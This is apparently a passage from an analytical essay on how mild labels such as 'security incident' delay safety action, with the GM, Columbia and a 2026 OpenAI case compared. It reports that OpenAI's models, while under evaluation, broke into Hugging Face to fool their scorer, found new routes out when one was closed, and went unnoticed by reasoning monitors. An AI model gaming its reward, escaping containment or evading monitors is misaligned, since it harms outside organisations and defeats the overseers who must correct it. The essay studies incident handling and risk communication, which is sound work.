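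The best evidence for the influence of a label is OpenAI's September statement, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI wrote that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" because it involved a "platform-level compromise". It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The label "security issue" can direct people to the wrong question, even though it isn't mild. People handling a security incident ask how the intruder got in and how to keep it out, while people handling misalignment ask why the model tried to get in and whether it will try another way once the first is closed. The response of 5 July fits the security pattern. Staff closed the hole and restarted the tests, and the models found another within a day or so.

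But the September statement is about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July. It doesn't describe what staff thought on 27 June or 5 July, so it can't explain why they let the tests continue. Once OpenAI knew about the intrusion, the security label did not prevent drastic action. The company began shutting down the hacking test at once, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

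Labelling the problem as one of security may have delayed the discovery of other incidents, because a search for security breaches would not necessarily find models that posted unwanted material on other organisations' websites. OpenAI notified dozens of affected organisations after a broader review, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The company said that such posting falls "outside traditional security categories" and named it "agent spam". "Spam" makes it sound like a nuisance, but OpenAI introduced the term while it was telling more people about the problem. The size of the review could also explain any delay.

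The word "evaluation" may have mattered more than any of these labels. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability. Signs of hacking are expected during such a test, so they would not cause alarm. OpenAI has not said that the staff reasoned this way, but it would explain their advice even if euphemism played no part.

OpenAI's own explanation is mostly that the leaders who handled the July incident lacked information. They did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May and responders had found it in June. If this is accurate, a mild label could not have led them to misjudge the message board, since they had not heard of it. This explanation doesn't account for the advice of 27 June, because the people who gave it knew about the message board.

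Monitoring was also poor. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasises that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved that version with hindsight, so the estimate may be generous. As with the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the police, much of the delay passed before anyone knew there was a problem to describe.

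Writing "misalignment" on the incident report of 5 July would have been blunter and more accurate, but it might not have helped, because OpenAI had no procedure for responding to misalignment. OpenAI wrote that models' behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and it began adding a misalignment procedure to its response plan only after the intrusion. The new plan is meant to specify who can stop a test.

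Outside investigators have not settled the matter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 700 copies of the models took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This supports calling the behaviour reward hacking, and shows how broad the term is. But OpenAI chose the dates they studied, and they did not examine its own investigation process. They set out to explain what the models did, and their findings can't show why staff let the test run.

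Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The models' reasoning is much better documented than that of the people who were supposed to supervise them. Testing the effect of a label would require evidence of how those people reasoned.

### Ranking the evidence

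| Case | Label | Who applied it | What it led to | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2004–05 | "Customer convenience" | Staff working on the Cobalt | They weighed fixes against cost and closed the complaint | No recall until 2014 |
| Columbia, October 2002 | An "action", not an "in-flight anomaly" | Shuttle programme managers | Flights continued while staff studied the foam | Foam hit Columbia in January |
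| Columbia, January 2003 | "Turnaround issue" | The chair of the mission management team | Inspection could wait until after landing | Seven astronauts died |
| OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | None in OpenAI's accounts | On-call staff gave the advice | The test continued | The models kept their access until the outage |
| OpenAI, 5 July 2026 | "Security incident" | Incident responders | Staff repaired the service and tests resumed in two days | Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11–13 July |

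GM is the strongest case. Staff recorded the label years before the recall, and it allowed them to reject a fix because of its cost. An investigator with access to the company's documents concluded that they could not have rejected the fix for that reason under a different label. The main weakness of the case is that staff believed the label was accurate. They would not have learned how the airbags worked from a blunter name, though a safety classification might have brought in somebody who knew.

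Columbia ranks second, although its investigators were more independent than Valukas and had recordings and emails from the time. In the October 2002 decision, a milder category delayed action. In January, however, managers would probably have made the same decisions under a different label, because of their beliefs about foam, their schedule and their sense that nothing could be done. Someone who cares most about the independence of the source could reasonably rank Columbia first.

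The evidence that mild labels delayed action is much weaker for OpenAI than for the two cases ranked above it. OpenAI's accounts show that staff saw warnings and let the tests continue, but not that wording was the reason. The incident record from 27 June could change this ranking. If the on-call staff wrote "reward hacking" in it, and OpenAI's rules let them leave reward hacking to the researchers, the case would closely resemble GM's. If they wrote that the models had escaped and were coordinating, but still advised against stopping the test, mild language would not explain their decision.

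## What can counteract distancing language, and does it work?

The simplest remedy is to replace the mild word with a blunter one. In Stanley and Neck's experiments, keeping the mild word but explaining it removed only part of its effect.

But blunter words have drawbacks. Some imply facts nobody has established. "Beating", for example, suggests harder blows than "spanking". Others make the speaker sound naive, which is why Cohn stopped using plain English with the nuclear strategists. People also disagree about which words are plain, as they did in an August 2026 argument over the Hugging Face intrusion.

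### "Civilizations", or text files on a shared drive

Two technical reports, totaling 129 pages, had described how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 29 August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story "in plain English" in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He described three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. He wrote that the models "became giddy with excitement" when they found one another's messages, and he compared two of them to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

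Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called this account "dangerously misleading". He argues that software agents do not experience time, want things or die, and that writing as if they did distracts readers from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, misleads them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages campaigns for AI rights. Marcus (2026) reprints the core of this argument and agrees with it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. The economist Christian Catalini also thought the language drew attention to the wrong problem. In a post quoted in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026), he advised readers to "follow the money", because companies in a race have a strong incentive to neglect security.

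*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), an article for Nosian Magazine, describes both sides of the dispute over humanising terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had described agents as sacrificing themselves for the swarm. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objected the day before Patel's essay appeared, and wanted AI safety researchers to drop "loaded language" such as "suicide" and stay rigorous.

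Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied to a different critic that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of models as tools expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name Roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than avoiding human terms at all costs. Hurley concludes that neither a person's employer nor their profession predicts which side they take.

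Patel defended the essay in an addendum, writing that the agents' behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without concepts such as intention and collaboration. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, adds that human terms make behaviour easier to predict. Someone who thinks of agents as broadly human-like would expect some to organise a hierarchy and others to refuse to cooperate, whereas someone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new explanation for each event. Goedecke does not claim that agents have feelings, just as people who say that Amazon "wants" something do not believe that the company has a mind.

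The words people use for AI models are less closely tied to whom they blame than Seth and Catalini suggest. The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes, wrote that the agents "literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". This makes the models sound harmless, but Kubin was scathing about OpenAI's staff. Patel used human terms for the models and also blamed the company, writing that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy" about checking for cheating.

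Goedecke's argument matters more for people who supervise models. OpenAI's staff closed one route to the internet, and the models found another. Someone who thought the models were trying to get out might have expected that. But Goedecke mostly explains events that had already happened, which is easier than predicting them. A fairer test would give engineers the first week of logs, described in one vocabulary or the other, and ask them what the models would do next. Words for purpose, such as "kept looking for a way out", might be enough for this, without words for feelings, such as "giddy".

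### Rules for removing human terms

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie share Brookings' concern that humanising language hides who is accountable for a system. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they suggest replacing it with descriptions of what people use a system for, with those people as the ones who act.

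| Usual wording | Bender and Inie's replacement | Effect on distancing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Shows who acted |
| Chatbots are good at | Chatbots are good for | Directs attention to the user's purpose |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | Warns that nobody has checked the output, but is too long for daily use |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Hides the fault, which is that the output is false |

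The last replacement, "undesirable output", makes the software sound less human but is more euphemistic than the original term. It resembles the "undesirable responses" in Anthropic's September system card. "False statement" would avoid both the human comparison and the euphemism, although Bender and Inie might object that software does not state anything.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender also tested humanising language. They showed 954 people descriptions of invented products, written with or without human terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The study did not measure whom people would blame if a product hurt someone, so the accountability argument remains untested.

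### Danger in speeches, risk in procedures

Leading developers already use blunt language about harm, but mostly outside the documents they base decisions on. In *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, Parra-Orlandoni (2026) writes that "danger is invoked and risk is administered", and gives an example from September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that misaligned systems could cause "catastrophic damage". Six days later, the company announced that it was bringing in outside evaluators to test its models and safeguards.

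In her account, danger talk is about what must never happen and who is to blame, and it can justify emergency powers. Risk talk is about probabilities and who manages them, and it leads to audits and reports. People who use one vocabulary may not accept an answer in the other. In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen testified to the US Senate after the press reported the company's internal research on harm to teenagers. Facebook could not have used better safety statistics to answer the accusation that it knew about the harm and carried on. Danger talk can fail too. During the pandemic, American governors quickly gained broad powers to close businesses but took months to work out the criteria for using them.

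Parra-Orlandoni also thinks central bankers heard only the words "catastrophic meltdown" in Rajan's 2005 warning. That example is less convincing, because Kohn answered Rajan's argument in detail.

A developer has to restate danger as measurable risk to some extent, because an engineer can test whether a model finds security flaws but cannot test it for "catastrophe". But the restatement can leave out the people at risk. Under one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company assesses residual risk by "taking into consideration the details of the risk assessment", the test results and the safeguards. A manager could follow that instruction without thinking about an injury, even if the chief executive gave frightening speeches.

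### Dread and small probabilities

Moving the frightening words into the risk reports could create another problem by making readers less sensitive to how likely a risk is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant event. To avoid losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. The higher chance made people willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock.

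The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. People who dread an outcome focus on it and give little thought to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he reported a small experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a risk of cancer. A gruesome description of the disease raised the amounts and reduced the effect of a tenfold difference in risk.

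Dread may not be the only reason people neglect probability. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, found that people are also less sensitive to it when the outcome is an ordinary object rather than money, perhaps because they can't easily multiply an object by a percentage. Either way, a sentence such as "this model could help kill millions of people" might provoke much the same reaction whether the chance was 9% or 0.01%, and a release committee needs to tell those cases apart.

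Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation expert, wanted a president to feel more dread. In *Preventing Nuclear War* (1981), he proposed putting the nuclear launch code in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president everywhere, carrying a large knife. To fire the weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer and cut out the capsule. Friends at the Pentagon were horrified when Fisher told them the idea. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that he "might never push the button."

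Fisher told this as a joke at the Pentagon's expense. His point was that a president who is unwilling to kill one person should hesitate to kill millions. But the objection has some force. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the president would retaliate, so the capsule might make an attack more likely. The proposal also wouldn't help a president distinguish between wars, because stabbing the volunteer would be equally horrible whether the missiles would kill 10,000 people or 100 million. That doesn't matter to someone who thinks no launch could be justified and simply wants a barrier.

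Nobody adopted or tested the proposal. An AI developer could serve the same purpose by requiring the executive who approves a release to read the worst test transcripts in full. Unlike the capsule, the transcripts would give the executive information relevant to the decision.

### Numbers beside the words

American intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change use fixed scales that give each probability word a numerical range. Such a scale works only if readers use it, and most do not look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several ways of presenting the intelligence agencies' scale to 924 people. With no scale, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help substantially. Putting the range in brackets after the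 word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the figure to 66%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested the same remedy on statements from climate reports, in many languages and 24 countries. Readers understood the probability terms better when the numerical ranges appeared in the sentence, though many still misread them.

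One set of experiments suggests that stating risks in numbers can change decisions as well as improve understanding. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals descriptions of possible operations, with the chances stated in words or in numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. These participants resemble managers at an AI developer more than students do, but their decisions were hypothetical.

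But in the experiments, using numbers also made the professionals more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially if their estimates were poor. An AI developer would face this problem because it would have to estimate its own risks. Staff could give ranges, or several people could estimate separately before comparing answers.

### Outcomes in a table

People choose differently when they see survival figures instead of mortality figures, or a count instead of a percentage. A writer can counter this by giving the figure in more than one form and naming the outcome each time. The best test comes from medicine. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) replaced the small print in drug advertisements with a short table of what happened to people who took the drug and people who did not. When participants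 chose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of those with the table picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those with the usual text.

This trial is unusual because one answer was better than the other, so it shows that the table improved people's choices rather than just making them more cautious. But it tested the table as a whole, not the combination of percentages and counts. In a later trial by two of the same researchers, people understood percentages slightly better than counts. A count may still be worth adding because it reminds managers that the figure refers to people.

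For a chatbot, the rows of such a table could be "encouraged a suicidal user", "gave no helpline number" and "answered safely". Each row could show a percentage and a weekly number of people for the old and new models.

### Limits stated as deaths

Before it tests a model, a company can also decide how much harm it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a cap on the expected number of deaths a year.

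Other industries have such limits. For American aircraft, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Regulators often set stricter or separate limits for accidents that kill many people, because one death every year and a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths have the same average.

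Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Measuring every risk in deaths could also show a company whether it was tolerating more danger from hacking than from biology. However, nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a strict limit would give staff an incentive to produce low estimates. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Across industries and countries, the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

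For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Risk thresholds should inform a release decision but not settle it.

When a limit is written in words, a developer can interpret it after testing its model, as Anthropic did in April 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that, taken "at face value", its wording for novel weapons meant that this model and "many models already" gave significant help. The company did not treat the model as having passed the threshold. It said that such a literal reading "does not map on to the safety risks that our RSP focuses on" and that it would probably revise the text, which it did in May. Anthropic may have been right that the old wording missed the real danger. But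 if the limit had been a number of deaths, the company would have had to defend an estimate of deaths rather than its interpretation of the wording.

Anterola and colleagues tried to produce such estimates. For hacking, they calculated that public access to a highly capable model could add about $68 billion of damage a year. They present this as an illustration, because many of the inputs are their own guesses and the total ignores how AI helps defenders. For biological risks, which are among the dangers that worry developers most, they assigned no values to the number of attacks or casualties. They therefore produced no expected number of deaths, which would have described the harm most plainly.

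Developers' safety frameworks typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some use the phrase "risk threshold" for something else. The framework that assesses "residual risk" defines its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out an attack, and they do not specify a probability or number of deaths.

### Sentences that say who acted

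A writer can restore a missing agent by making the company the subject of the sentence. The experiments with Mrs Smith and the napkin suggest that readers would then blame the company more, though not necessarily more accurately.

Saying who acted can also discourage people from reporting. US aviation authorities limit the penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes, because the authorities would rather learn about near misses than punish the pilots involved. An AI developer could avoid this problem by naming the company or team in its incident reports rather than individual employees.

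### Stories that stick

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of concrete language on people who build AI. The researchers first observed meetings at a technology organisation that had templates, training and a team for responsible AI ("RAI"), which its data scientists mostly ignored. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist said there were none for this project. The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender bias had led people to think responsible AI did not apply to their own work.

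The researchers therefore built a system that uses a language model to write short stories about harm from a developer's own product. In one example, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessibility lift because people rarely use it. When the lift breaks down, the only employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. The researchers call such stories "sticky" and designed them to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant.

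Twenty-nine practitioners then looked for ways their own projects might harm people. Everyone did one task without stories. For a second task, the researchers randomly gave some people two sticky stories and others two ordinary stories of similar length that a language model had written from a simple request.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
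| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

One participant, who worked on software that generates code, said at first that its social harms were very low. The participant spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the sticky stories, they called one implausible but then accepted that the software might work less well for people whose code was not in English.

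The study is small, and the people who later received sticky stories had spent less time on the first task. The difference between the groups remained large after the researchers adjusted for this initial gap. Some of the extra time could reflect confusion, but confusion would not explain the new categories of harm. The sticky stories were also more concrete, more severe and more surprising than the ordinary ones, so the experiment can't show which quality mattered.

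The study also doesn't show that stories change decisions. Two months later, nine participants answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories described actions such as stricter checks on training data, but that is a small sample. The tasks concerned unfair treatment and stereotypes, not weapons or models that escape control. People who already cared about responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story, so sticky stories might help a product team at an AI developer more than a safety team that thinks about disasters every day.

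The stories are fiction, and the system selects them for severity, not likelihood. They are suitable when staff are listing what could go wrong. When a committee later judges how likely each harm is, a vivid story could encourage the probability neglect that Sunstein described. Nahar and colleagues found that some of the stories were too dramatic for readers to relate to.

### One sentence from a system card, rewritten

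In September 2026, Anthropic wrote of alignment risks that "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". Here is a version that puts numbers beside the words, describes the outcome, adds a count and says who acts:

> We trained this model and are releasing it. We think there is a low chance (0.1% to 1%) that, within a year, it will act against our intentions and help cause a disaster that kills at least a million people. If we made 1,000 releases like this one, we would expect 1 to 10 of them to end that way. In June, we thought the chance for our previous model was very low (below 0.1%).

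The percentages, the time limit and the number of deaths are invented, because Anthropic's sentence contains none. Anthropic's real estimates could be far lower. But figures like these let a reader calculate the expected harm and compare the risk with others. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths. That 0.1% is also a thousand times the highest yearly chance that any industry in Koessler and colleagues' comparison accepts for an accident that kills only 1,000 people. A manager who saw that would want to know what benefit justified the risk, or whether the estimate was wrong.

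The rewritten passage is several times as long as the original. A developer could not rewrite every sentence of a long system card this way, but it could rewrite the few conclusions a release depends on. The passage contains no story because describing a vivid disaster next to a small percentage might make the percentage harder to take in.

### Ranking the remedies

It is easy to show that blunt words make people judge an act more harshly. A remedy should do more than that and help people judge more accurately, or notice what they would have missed. By that standard, numbers in the text have the best support:

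| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness | Use at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ranges beside probability words | Readers' understanding doubled, and professionals became more cautious | Estimating in numbers can increase overconfidence | Individuals give estimates, but Anthropic's risk report relies on words |
| Named outcomes with figures | More than twice as many people chose the better drug | Tested on patients' choices, not company decisions | OpenAI published a percentage of users in distress but no count |
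| Concrete stories | Developers noticed more kinds of harm | One small study, with no release decisions | None known |
| Saying who acted | Repeated experiments on blame | More blame may not be fairer blame | Anthropic partly did so in its October incident report |
| Limits stated as expected deaths | Long use in other industries | Nobody can estimate the deaths reliably | OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths but sets no probability |
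| Blunter words in general | Many experiments on judgement | Can add facts and encourage probability neglect | Common in public warnings, rarer in reports on models |

Someone who gives most weight to replication could reasonably rank naming who acted above using stories. Limits stated as deaths rank low because the estimates they need are missing, and they would rank higher if those estimates improved. They are the only remedy in the table that could commit a company to stop, because under the others managers could read a clear description of a danger and still release the model.

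AI developers have used parts of several remedies, but no developer is known to have tested whether these remedies change its decisions. Numerical ranges for risk terms would be the easiest to start with, because a company that already writes "low" and "very low" only has to agree on the range each term stands for.
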